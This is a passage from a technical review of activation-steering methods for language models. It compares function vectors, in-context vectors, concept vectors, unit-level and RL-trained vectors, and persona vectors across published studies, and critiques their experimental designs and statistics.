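This rule removes failures as well as meaningless successes, so a vector could break up to 40% of the outputs and still score 100% on the rest. If 40% of outputs were ungraded and all of them counted as failures, the detoxification score would fall from 96.2% to 58%, below the unsteered model's 67.2%. The sentiment score would fall to 52%, still more than twice the unsteered score. This is the worst case, and the actual losses may be smaller.

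The function vector's detoxification score is also weak evidence. Its spread was 33.1 points around a mean of 40.5%, so some of these vectors may have improved detoxification while others made it much worse. It is also unclear which model was used for this task, because the column heading lists Llama 2 and the caption lists Pythia. The drop on sentiment transfer is stronger evidence, because the spreads there were only about 2 points.

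Brumley and colleagues do not explain why function vectors would make reviews more negative. One possible reason is that some of the complaints' tone remains in the average, because the demonstrations contain ten complaints as well as ten positive rewrites and the function-vector procedure subtracts nothing. An in-context vector comes from the difference between the complaints and the rewrites, which cancels much of what they share. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the heads in a function vector attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which were all positive here.

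### Transfer to natural text

For the functional tasks, Brumley and colleagues also placed the input inside ordinary sentences, using templates from Todd and colleagues. One template begins "A couple of years ago I visited" and then names a country. In the original experiments, GPT-J continued the Italy version with a visit to Florence, but with the capital-city vector it wrote about Rome. Brumley and colleagues accepted the right answer anywhere in the output, because a natural continuation often starts with a word such as "the".

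Accuracy fell for both methods. Function vectors still did considerably better than no steering on every task, while in-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and lost nearly all of it on others. Brumley and colleagues concluded that in-context vectors overfit to the style of their demonstrations, and that top-down methods may be especially sensitive to changes in setting.

The conclusion about in-context vectors is well supported, since the format of the demonstrations also made such a difference on capitalisation and on the behavioural tasks. The broader conclusion about top-down methods is not well supported, partly because function vectors also depend on format. When Todd and colleagues tested theirs on 20 other prompt templates without examples, GPT-J's average accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 57.5% on the original template and about 6% without the vector.

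*Causality ≠ Invariance* found a much stronger dependence. Function vectors for the same relation, such as antonyms, were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations but the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. By this measure, the vectors reflected the type of question more than the task.

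The extraction format also changed how function vectors affected the model's output. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. When the researchers instead chose heads that represented a relation similarly across formats, the resulting vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. However, these vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors on prompts that matched the extraction format.

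Some top-down vectors also transfer well. Nadaf built difference-of-means vectors for 12 tasks from one prompt template and tested them on seven other templates. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the others. Among the nine tasks where the vectors worked at all, the largest loss was 17.6 points, for translation into Spanish.

This test was easier than natural text would be, because every template contained a word that hinted at the task, such as "antonym" or "capital". Still, the result suggests that in-context vectors transfer poorly because of how researchers build and apply them, and that other top-down vectors need not transfer poorly.

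### Changing the layers

Function vectors and in-context vectors normally enter the model at different places, so Brumley and colleagues tested each kind at one, two or four middle layers. They also tested function vectors at every layer.

On functional tasks, every change lowered accuracy for both methods. On behavioural tasks, the changes also made in-context vectors worse but improved function vectors. Moving the function vector from layer 11 to a middle layer raised its average behavioural score by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised the score by up to 21.36%. When it was added at more than two layers, the text started to become incoherent.

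Brumley and colleagues took this as evidence that function vectors contain some information about behaviour, and that the mechanisms for broad behaviours may sit somewhat later in the model than those for precise tasks.

The gains look smaller next to the unsteered scores. In the appendix table, function vectors average 28% across the two behavioural tasks, and the unsteered model averages 45.5%. The paper does not specify whether 21.36% means percentage points or a proportional increase. A gain of 21.36 points would bring the function vector average to about 49%, barely better than no steering, while a proportional increase would bring it to 34%. This check is rough because the detoxification scores in the appendix may come from a different model from those in the layer tests.

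A vector added at two neighbouring layers also reaches the later layers at roughly twice its original strength. The 21.36% gain could therefore come from the extra strength, the new position or both. Moving the vector to a single middle layer keeps the strength the same, so the 10.36% gain is the better evidence that position matters.

The in-context vectors have the reverse problem. Adding one at a single layer instead of all 32 removes most of the push unless the researcher raises the strength to compensate, and the paper mentions no such adjustment. In-context vectors may need many layers, or they may just have been too weak in this test.

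### Do behaviours depend on a few attention heads?

To explain their results, Brumley and colleagues proposed that a few attention heads carry a precise task but not a broad behaviour, so a method that builds its vector from 20 heads would miss most of the behaviour. They also suggested that an in-context vector, as a single direction taken from the whole activation space, probably does not contain the fine mechanism of a precise task.

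The evidence for the explanation about heads is correlational. For each task, the researchers added up the causal indirect effects of the top 20 heads, meaning how much each head's average output raised the probability of the right answer. The total was high for capital cities, where function vectors worked well, and low for detoxification, where they worked badly. The researchers describe the correlation between this total and function vector performance across tasks as strong.

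With only six tasks, even a strong correlation is estimated imprecisely. If the correlation were 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.99. The tasks also fall into two groups, four with short answers and two with long ones, so anything that differs between the groups, such as answer length, would produce a similar correlation. The correlation would be more informative if it held within a larger set of only functional tasks.

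Nadaf describes a case in which testing only a few tasks was misleading. A preliminary study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between how similar two steering vectors were and how well one worked on the other's template. Most of that pattern arose because two of the three tasks had barely worked. With 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model.

The causal scores are also doubtful for behavioural tasks. When an answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues measure the probability of only the first, but a positive review has no single correct first token. A head that made the whole review more positive could therefore score near zero.

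Shuffling the answers creates another difficulty, which Brumley and colleagues do not discuss. A shuffled prompt about capitals no longer demonstrates the task. But shuffling a prompt about reviews might pair a complaint about a restaurant with praise for a car rental firm, and all ten answers would still be positive.

The model can still learn from such a prompt that it should write something positive. Restoring one head's normal output then adds little, even if that head is important for positive tone. This procedure would produce the low causal scores seen on behavioural tasks whether or not a few heads carry the behaviour.

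Some direct evidence suggests that heads can specialise in a behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained a linear probe on each attention head in a Gemma 3 model to detect sycophancy. Only the probes on a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers, were highly accurate. Probe accuracy is not causal evidence, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that broad behaviours are always spread thinly across the model.

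Function vectors also fail on some tasks with short, definite answers. Todd and colleagues found that they had little effect in GPT-J when the task was to give synonyms or label a film review as positive or negative. So the division between functional and behavioural tasks is at most part of the explanation.

### Unequal treatment of the two methods

Brumley and colleagues mostly followed each method's original recipe, which leaves many differences besides the one between bottom-up and top-down.

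| Choice | Function vectors | In-context vectors | Probably favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Not scaled | Best value for each task | In-context vectors |
| Number of examples | Fixed | Best number for each task | In-context vectors |
| Demonstration format | One standard format | Chosen separately for functional and behavioural tasks | In-context vectors |
| Amount of data | 100 prompts with ten examples each, plus 25 shuffled prompts | A set of pairs, five in the first experiments | Function vectors |
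| Contrast on functional tasks | Real answers in the wrong places | Random strings | Function vectors |
| Site | One layer that suits functional tasks | Every layer and token position | Function vectors on functional tasks, in-context vectors on behavioural ones |
| First-word scoring | Close to the test that selects the heads | Unrelated to how the vector is built | Function vectors |
| Very repetitive outputs, appendix only | Ungraded, but less common on average | Ungraded, and more common on average | In-context vectors |

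The tuning differed because function vectors at other strengths gave incoherent text, although Da Silva and colleagues later had more success with tuning. Brumley and colleagues also varied the number of shuffled prompts, which took a lot of compute and made no significant difference.

Using too few heads may also have hurt the performance of function vectors. Brumley and colleagues used 20 heads, the number Todd and colleagues had used for the base version of the same model. But Llama 2-Chat has had further training after pretraining, and Da Silva and colleagues found that models with such training gained more from larger sets of heads.

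Picking the best of many in-context vectors can by itself inflate the score, because some vectors will do well on a particular set of test questions by luck. The more vectors a researcher tries, the luckier the best one is likely to be. Choosing the vector on separate data would prevent this, but the paper does not mention doing so. The effect would be largest on sentiment transfer, where results varied widely between sets of demonstrations.

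Tuning helped the in-context vectors on functional tasks, but they still lost, by 31 points on capitalisation even with the better format. Tuning the function vectors as well would probably have widened the gap. The random strings are a more serious problem, because they give the in-context vector only an imprecise representation of the task. A contrast between right and wrong capitals might have worked much better. The result is good evidence that function vectors beat this kind of in-context vector on short answers in Llama 2-Chat, but it doesn't show much about top-down vectors in general.

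The behavioural result is less secure because most of the setup differences that matter for behaviour favoured in-context vectors. These had a tuned strength and a format chosen for the task, and they were applied at every token of a long output. Function vectors had a fixed strength and were applied at a layer chosen for one-word answers, which the layer tests showed was a poor choice for behaviour.

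Tuning would also have changed the finding that function vectors can make a behaviour worse. A strength close to zero leaves the model almost unsteered, so a search that included small values would have raised the function vector's score on sentiment transfer from 15.4% to about 23.8%, the score without steering. A negative strength might have pushed the reviews in the right direction. Brumley and colleagues did not run the same search for both methods, so it is unknown whether a tuned function vector could match an in-context vector.

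## Choosing a method for precise input-output tasks

In the direct test, function vectors beat in-context vectors on all four functional tasks, but only in one model, Llama 2-Chat. This result is useful for choosing a method only if function vectors also work in other models and on other kinds of prompts.

### Function vectors and task vectors across 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On most of the same models they also tested task vectors, which replace the model's state at one layer instead of adding to it. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and single-word translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

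They compared each vector's accuracy on prompts without examples with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. Every method got a search over all layers. The default function vectors had a strength of 1 and one of two set sizes, such as 2 or 16 heads in the smaller models. The full search tried up to eight set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 heads, and eight strengths. This table gives the percentage of model–task pairs that passed each threshold:

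| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came close to ordinary few-shot prompting in only a fifth of cases. The 52% after the full search is probably too high. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the search covers 2,048 combinations, and Da Silva and colleagues seem to have chosen the best combination on the same 50 test words they used for the final score, so some of the chosen combinations will have scored well by luck.

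The search for task vectors covered only the choice of layer, so the fairer comparison is with the default function vectors, whose search was nearly as small. In that comparison, task vectors did better at every threshold. They also worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. A task vector is a sensible first attempt for a large model because it needs no causal search over heads. However, further training after pretraining tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

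The percentages depend on the mix of tasks. Eight of the 11 tasks are translation, and translation out of English was hard to trigger in many models. Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether properties such as the number of layers or heads explained the differences between models. They found no pattern, so nobody can yet tell from a model's specifications whether a function vector will work in it.

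The study included no top-down vectors, so it shows how often function vectors work but not how often they beat the alternatives. Nadaf's difference-of-means vectors give some idea of how well the alternatives perform. In 56 of 72 model–task pairs, their accuracy was at least 90% of the accuracy with five examples. The share is about the same among the 38 pairs where five examples gave at least 50% accuracy.

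That 78% is not comparable with the 52% for function vectors, because Nadaf named the task in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is", and accepted the answer anywhere in the first few tokens. Still, the 78% is hard to reconcile with the idea that top-down vectors are unsuited to precise tasks.

### How many heads carry a task

Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few attention heads carry a task. This fits GPT-J, where Da Silva and colleagues found the same few heads involved in every task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important heads varied from task to task. The Mistral model described earlier is a more serious exception, because its capital-city vector had little effect until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 heads.

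The capital-cities task is diffuse in some models, but in Llama 2-Chat, Brumley and colleagues found that the top 20 heads had a large combined effect on it, and the function vector worked well. So whether a task depends on a few heads seems to vary with the model as well as the task. This weakens any general rule that precise tasks depend on a few heads, and it makes the number of heads that suited one model a poor guide for another.

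Still, the Mistral result does not prove that the task needs 128 heads. Adding heads usually makes the summed vector longer, so a larger set also steers the model more strongly. The published plot for this case only covers strengths from 0.5 to 2, so 64 heads at a strength of 8 might have done as well.

The ranking of the heads could also be the problem. If it averages effects over all tasks, as the original procedure does, the heads that matter for capitals could rank low, and a large set would succeed because it is large enough to include them. This is plausible because the causal search did well in Pham and colleagues' experiments once they chose heads separately for each task. A cleaner test would rank the heads on capitals alone and rescale every vector to the same length before comparing set sizes.

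### Concept vectors and changes of format

Function vectors may fail when the prompt's format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* instead proposes a *concept vector*, built from attention heads that represent a relation similarly across formats.

The method uses seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. With 50 prompts for each combination, there are 1,050 prompts. For each head, the researchers compared its outputs on every pair of prompts $p$ and $q$ and computed

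$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p),\, a_{\ell j}(q)\big),\ \mathbb{1}[\text{same relation}]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation over all the pairs, and the last term is 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't. A head scores highly if its output is similar for an antonym prompt in English and a multiple-choice antonym question, but different for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt in the same format. The concept vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs, as in a function vector.

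In all four models tested, the two scores had none of their top five heads in common and at most four of their top 20. As with probing, a head can represent a relation consistently without having much effect on the answer.

The "salty" prompt described earlier contains three antonym pairs followed by two English–French translations. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B follows the translations, giving a probability of 49% to the beginning of a French word and only 2% to "sweet". This table lists the tokens that each antonym vector promoted most, in percentage points:

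| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31; "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French examples gave "Su" and "dou", which are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*. Both words can mean "sweet", so the vector kept the right relation but gave the answer in the wrong language. Exact-match scoring would count this as a failure, just like the opening bracket from multiple-choice questions, although the French result is much closer to working.

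The table covers one word in one model, at the layer where each vector worked best. Across relations and models, concept vectors were more consistent than function vectors when the formats differed, but weaker when the formats matched. The pull towards French was negligible in the smaller models.

A more serious limitation for most users is that concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can shift the model toward one of two tasks that the prompt already demonstrates, but they are a poor way to start a task that the prompt doesn't demonstrate. A user who knows the format in advance will probably do better with a function vector extracted from prompts in that format. The user can keep the same heads, since the researchers used one set of function vector heads for all three formats and changed only the averages.

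Nadaf tested a milder change, rewording the question, using templates written as natural sentences, questions, formal statements and code-like symbols. Vectors transferred no better within a style than between styles, but the template used for extraction mattered. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors scored anywhere from 10% to 92% on the template they were extracted from. Vectors that scored well on their own template also tended to transfer well to others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Trying several extraction templates is therefore worth the small extra effort.

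### What the logit lens can predict

Testing every layer takes time, so a quicker way to predict where steering will work would be useful. The logit lens, which reads an intermediate state as if it were the model's final state, is a natural candidate. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the lens's top token at each layer was the right answer. The main test used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, the lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked on a set, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Nadaf found that steering could work even where the lens could barely decode the answer. This happened in 10 of 72 model–task pairs, or 14 by another count in the same paper.

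Both studies use differences of means, but the vectors do different jobs:

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between | Prompts with the target answer and prompts with other answers | Prompts with examples of the task and prompts without |
| Intended effect | The same word for every input | The right word for each input |
| Steering score | Rise in the target token's probability | Right answer within a few tokens |
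| Lens score | Right answer is the top token | Right answer's first token is in the top ten |
| Best layers for steering | Late | Early or middle |

In one of Billa's demonstrations, the vector pushes the model from "London" to "Paris". At layer 22 of 26, it made Gemma 2 2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". At layer 13, where the lens found no right answers, the vector did nothing. Billa explains this with an approximation. If $C$ stands for the model's final step, which turns a state into token scores, then

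$$C(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}) \approx C(\mathbf{h}) + C(\mathbf{v})$$

and steering works if $C(\mathbf{v})$ gives the target word a high score. The argument makes sense for a vector that promotes one word near the end of the model.

In a functional task, the right output depends on the input. A capital-city vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Lima" for Peru, so it cannot work by promoting one fixed word. Later layers have to combine the vector with the input, so it needs to be added before the model has formed the answer. Nadaf's results fit this account. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, past-tense vectors worked best at about layer 14 on average, while the answers did not show up in the lens until about layer 24. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy looked like gibberish when Nadaf converted them into words. The original function vectors also have almost no effect when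 added at late layers.

So the difference in vectors explains most of the conflict, and the scoring probably explains some of the rest. In Nadaf's most striking case, capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% with the best template and averaged 66.5% over eight templates, while the lens reached 5.6%. The lens reading comes from unsteered prompts, on which the model rarely gave the capital anyway.

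Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the right token was still among the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, however, the lens output is the model's own next-token prediction. If the model usually names the right capital but its top ten next tokens almost never include it, the answer must usually come a few tokens later or begin with a different token from the one Nadaf counted. This case is therefore weak evidence that steering works through information the lens cannot read. The gap between the best steering layers and the layers the lens can read is better evidence, because it also appears on tasks where the answer does eventually show up in the lens output.

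Billa's correlations also need some caution because many of the 24 sets had lens accuracy near zero and hardly responded to steering, which raises the correlation. Among sets with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Each of these figures is based on 9 to 14 sets.

For a fixed target word, the lens is a quick guide to whether and where to steer. Users should not rely on it to decide whether to try a vector for a functional task. Billa's rule is to steer at the layer with the highest lens accuracy, which would add a function vector far too late in the model.

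### Mathematics and other multi-step answers

Almost all the evidence for function vectors comes from tasks with answers of one or two words. In a mathematics problem, the first token of a worked solution is a weak indicator of whether the result will be right, so the causal test has no obvious target. Two other approaches have raised accuracy on such problems. One selects very small parts of the model, and the other trains vectors on the final result.

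#### Selecting single activation units

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AUSteer, which changes at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations, in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They argue that steering a whole attention head is wasteful because some of its numbers help with a task and others hurt. In one head of Llama 2-Chat, changing a single number raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, slightly higher than the best method for steering the whole head achieved. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so some of its lead may be luck.

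AUSteer starts from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For each unit $i$, meaning one number in an activation vector, it computes the share of $N$ pairs in which the unit is higher on the correct answer:

$$r_i^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[x_i^{j,+} > x_i^{j,-}\right]$$

and likewise $r_i^-$, the share in which it is lower. It keeps the units with the most lopsided shares and rescales them while the model runs:

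$$x_i' = \begin{cases} (1 + \alpha r_i^+)\,x_i & \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^- \\ (1 - \alpha r_i^-)\,x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a unit's activation is higher on the correct answer in 90 of 100 pairs and $\alpha$ is 0.5, steering multiplies that activation by 1.45. This rule can move negative activations in the wrong direction. If a unit averages −2 on correct answers and −3 on incorrect ones, the rule selects it for strengthening, but multiplying −2 by 1.45 gives −2.9, which is closer to the average for incorrect answers.

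Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and MAWPS. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and problem set | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | AUSteer, attention heads | AUSteer, MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, SVAMP | 36.00 | 34.33 | 37.67 | 37.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, MAWPS | 51.83 | 55.21 | 56.06 | 58.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 67.67 | 68.00 | 71.00 | 70.00 |
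| Gemma 2 9B, MAWPS | 92.11 | 92.96 | 94.65 | 94.08 |
| Qwen3 8B, SVAMP | 68.67 | 71.67 | 76.33 | 71.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, MAWPS | 84.51 | 88.45 | 91.27 | 89.58 |

The gains are consistent but often small. The SVAMP scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of 300 questions, so Gemma's best gain is about ten more correct answers. Qwen3's gains are more convincing.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the choice of units matters by steering randomly chosen units in Gemma. Average accuracy over five datasets was 78.21% without steering, 79.08% with random units and 83.96% with AUSteer's units in the MLP layers. Most of the gain appears to come from how the units are selected. The exact counting rule matters much less, since choosing units by the size of their activation differences gave 83.12%.

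This control provides little evidence about mathematics. Three of the five datasets test commonsense reasoning, and one of them, COPA, accounts for about 70% of the total gain, with its score rising from 77.4% to 97.6%. Scores on the two mathematics datasets rose by only about two points each, and their random-unit results could be quite different from the average. The main results also lack a prompting baseline, which is important for this kind of task.

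#### Training vectors on the final result

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors for mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes $N$ answers to a problem $x$ with the vector in place, and a program checks the final result of each. Training then makes an answer $y$ more likely if its reward $r$ beats the average for that problem:

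$$a(x, y) = r(x, y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} r(x, y')$$

A positive $a$ raises the probability of the answer, and a negative one lowers it. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 answers each, or 2,048 full solutions, so getting a vector this way takes far more compute than averaging activations.

According to Sinii and colleagues, training a steering vector at every layer can match the accuracy of training the whole model. To see how the vectors work, they also trained them one at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained model across six mathematics benchmarks.

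No later layers can process a vector added at the last layer, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. The token it boosted most was "To", mainly as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the most boosted word was "Step" and the effects were weaker. When the model always chose its most likely next token, adding "Step" to the prompt gave higher accuracy than the last-layer vector.

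Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from a better opening word, on problems the model could already solve. Not every trained vector is this simple. In Qwen, a vector one layer earlier raised accuracy further, mostly through the final MLP layer, and also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". Still, when any vector appears to improve multi-step accuracy, a user can run a quick check by finding which opening words it promotes and trying those words in the prompt.

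Vectors trained on one model sometimes work on a related model, which could avoid retraining. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved the instruction-tuned version 74% as much as that version's own vectors did. Transfer was unpredictable in the Qwen family, where vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a vector

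These results are a reason to test methods on the user's own model rather than choose one because it is called bottom-up or top-down. For a task with short, definite answers, the following order is reasonable.

1. **Try few-shot prompting.** In Nadaf's results, the steered model beat a prompt with five examples in 40 of 72 model–task pairs, but in only 7 of the 27 pairs where the examples already gave at least 80% accuracy. If examples work well, the main reason to steer is to avoid including them in every prompt. If they work badly, the outputs may show a formatting problem that is easier to fix than the activations. A function vector also needs prompts that the model completes correctly, so a task that fails with examples leaves little to average.

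2. **Measure how concentrated the causal effect is.** The user scores the heads on this task alone, then repeats the scoring on new shuffled prompts to see whether the same heads come out on top. Building vectors from, say, 2, 16, 64 and 256 heads, all rescaled to the same length, shows whether extra heads help for reasons other than a stronger push. If accuracy levels off early, a function vector suits the task. If it keeps rising into the hundreds, a task vector or a difference of means is likely to be simpler and may work as well.

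3. **Search heads, layer and strength together.** A coarse grid is enough to begin with, and it should include a few extraction templates. The search needs its own labelled examples, with others held back for the final score, because the best of 2,000 settings on 50 words will look better than it is. Reading some complete outputs will catch vectors that get the first word right and then produce nonsense. Any rival method should get a search of similar size.

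4. **Test a second format.** Rewording the question is too easy a test. Switching from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, or changing the language of the examples, is more likely to expose a vector that has learned the layout. If accuracy collapses, the user can extract a separate vector for each format. Concept vectors are worth trying when the prompt will already contain examples of the task.

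## Choosing a method for shifting behaviour, style or topic

In-context vectors beat function vectors on both behavioural tasks in the direct test, but most of the set-up favoured in-context vectors. The larger studies that followed leave out function vectors, but they do compare plain difference-of-means vectors with prompts and newer methods. Their results differ for personality traits, style and topics, so a method that works well for making a model more cheerful may work poorly for making it mention fishing.

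### Personality traits

Anthropic's *persona vectors* (2025) are difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the automated pipeline that builds them. It generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 40 questions, 20 for building the vector and 20 for testing it. The model answers the first 20 under every instruction, and a judge model rates each answer for the trait and for coherence. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and for those that show the opposite.

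The same model writes both sides of the contrast, so the vector doesn't pick up another model's writing style. Using five instructions on each side also makes the vector less dependent on the wording of any one instruction.

Persona vectors are fairly good at suppressing a trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three models whose trait levels were 4–34% without steering. At the highest strength, these levels fell below 6% and coherence stayed above 89%, except that coherence fell to 40% when they suppressed hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B.

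Amplifying a trait is harder. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At the same coherence as prompting, the plain vectors scored 29–35 out of 100 for the traits, against 72–96 for prompts. Letting coherence fall to 80 raised the vectors' scores to 46–75. A user who needs fluent text will therefore get a much weaker trait from a vector than from a prompt.

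Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found the same asymmetry for six traits. Coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's text had become incoherent. MMLU requires only a one-letter answer to each question, so a model can still score well when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

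MMLU can also miss effects on safety. Tang and colleagues studied *preventative steering*, in which researchers add a trait's vector while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then remove the vector. Unlike ordinary activation steering, this changes the weights, but it gives some idea of what a persona vector affects besides its own trait. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. Hallucination fell much less, and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points.

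That side effect may mainly reflect the vector preventing damage from fine-tuning, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised the success rate on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered compliance with unsafe requests on another test. Each figure comes from a single run.

A user may not need a vector made for the exact trait they want to change. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for roles can rival a targeted contrastive vector at changing sycophancy. However, the researchers narrowed the set of roles after seeing results and did not check for side effects on general abilities.

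### From broad to specific requests

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests the same aim at three levels of detail. The first level sets an intent, such as showing high enthusiasm. The second sets a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis. The third requires particular wording, such as the word "hooray". It covers personality, sentiment and features of language such as redundancy, with eight concepts per level for each area.

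Xu and colleagues built vectors from 70 pairs of answers per concept and chose each vector's strength on five further examples. A judge model rated the same three qualities as in AxBench, this time from 0 to 4, and the score is again their harmonic mean. The methods included RePS, a form of preference training. These are averages over the three areas and three models of seven to nine billion parameters:

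| Method | Intent | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Principal component | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

The difference of means still works when the request specifies manner rather than intent, but it fails almost completely when the request specifies exact wording. RePS keeps a little under half of its score on exact wording. Prompts work about equally well at every level.

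Which method works better also depends on the kind of behaviour. In all three models, the difference of means beat the prompt without examples on personality and language features but lost on sentiment. When three examples were added to the prompt, prompting won seven of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost one.

These results only partly support the divide between broad and precise tasks. A contrastive average gets worse as the request becomes very specific, but "hooray" is the same word for every input, while the answers in a functional task change with the input. SteerEval also includes no method that selects attention heads, so it cannot show that function vectors would do better on very specific requests.

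The failure on exact wording may also depend on how Xu and colleagues built and applied the vectors. Billa used a difference of means to make models produce a fixed word, but in late layers. Xu and colleagues steered Llama at layer 12 of 32 and Qwen at layer 14 of 28, without searching over layers. Their paired answers also differ as little as possible, so for "hooray" the contrast may be only one word in a whole answer. Their search usually selected a strength of 1, the lowest value chosen for any concept, which suggests that stronger steering did not produce the word either.

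Formatting instructions give similar results. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make four models follow instructions such as dividing a response into sections. A trained vector with a fixed strength at one layer achieved 11–19% accuracy, compared with 7–12% without steering and 62–86% with the instruction in the prompt. Some of these instructions include a number, such as "three sections", and a single vector for "sections" cannot specify that number. Prompting is the better choice when a user needs exact wording or layout.

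### Style and output language

Some changes of style are easy to measure, which makes it clear how they depend on settings. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for short answers and for answering in a different language. They contrasted 540 prompts with the same prompts plus a phrase such as "Be concise" to get the brevity vectors, and English sentences with sentences in each of nine other languages to get the language vectors. They tested four layers and five strengths in models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

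The brevity and language vectors both worked, but only with the right combination of layer and strength. Brevity steering generally worked best at the second-earliest layer tested, and language steering also worked better at earlier layers. At the latest layer, language steering scored close to zero at every strength, so increasing the strength does not make up for a badly chosen layer.

Kang and colleagues scaled all vectors to length one but still needed strengths of 1 to 8 for Llama and 10 to 80 for Qwen. A strength that works for one model family can therefore have almost no effect on another.

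### Topics and unwanted content in the vector

Plain difference-of-means vectors do worst at making a model mention a topic. They scored far below prompting on AxBench, whose concepts are mostly topics. Part of the problem may be that the examples also share a style or subject, so the vector contains more than the topic.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use examples of other concepts to remove some of that unwanted content. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ be the average activation for the target concept $t$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$ the mean of all the concepts' averages. For each concept $c$, they compute a matrix $S_c$ that records how far its activations spread from $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$ in each direction. They then compute

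$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c \qquad \mathbf{v}_t = W_t W_t^\top (\boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}_G)$$

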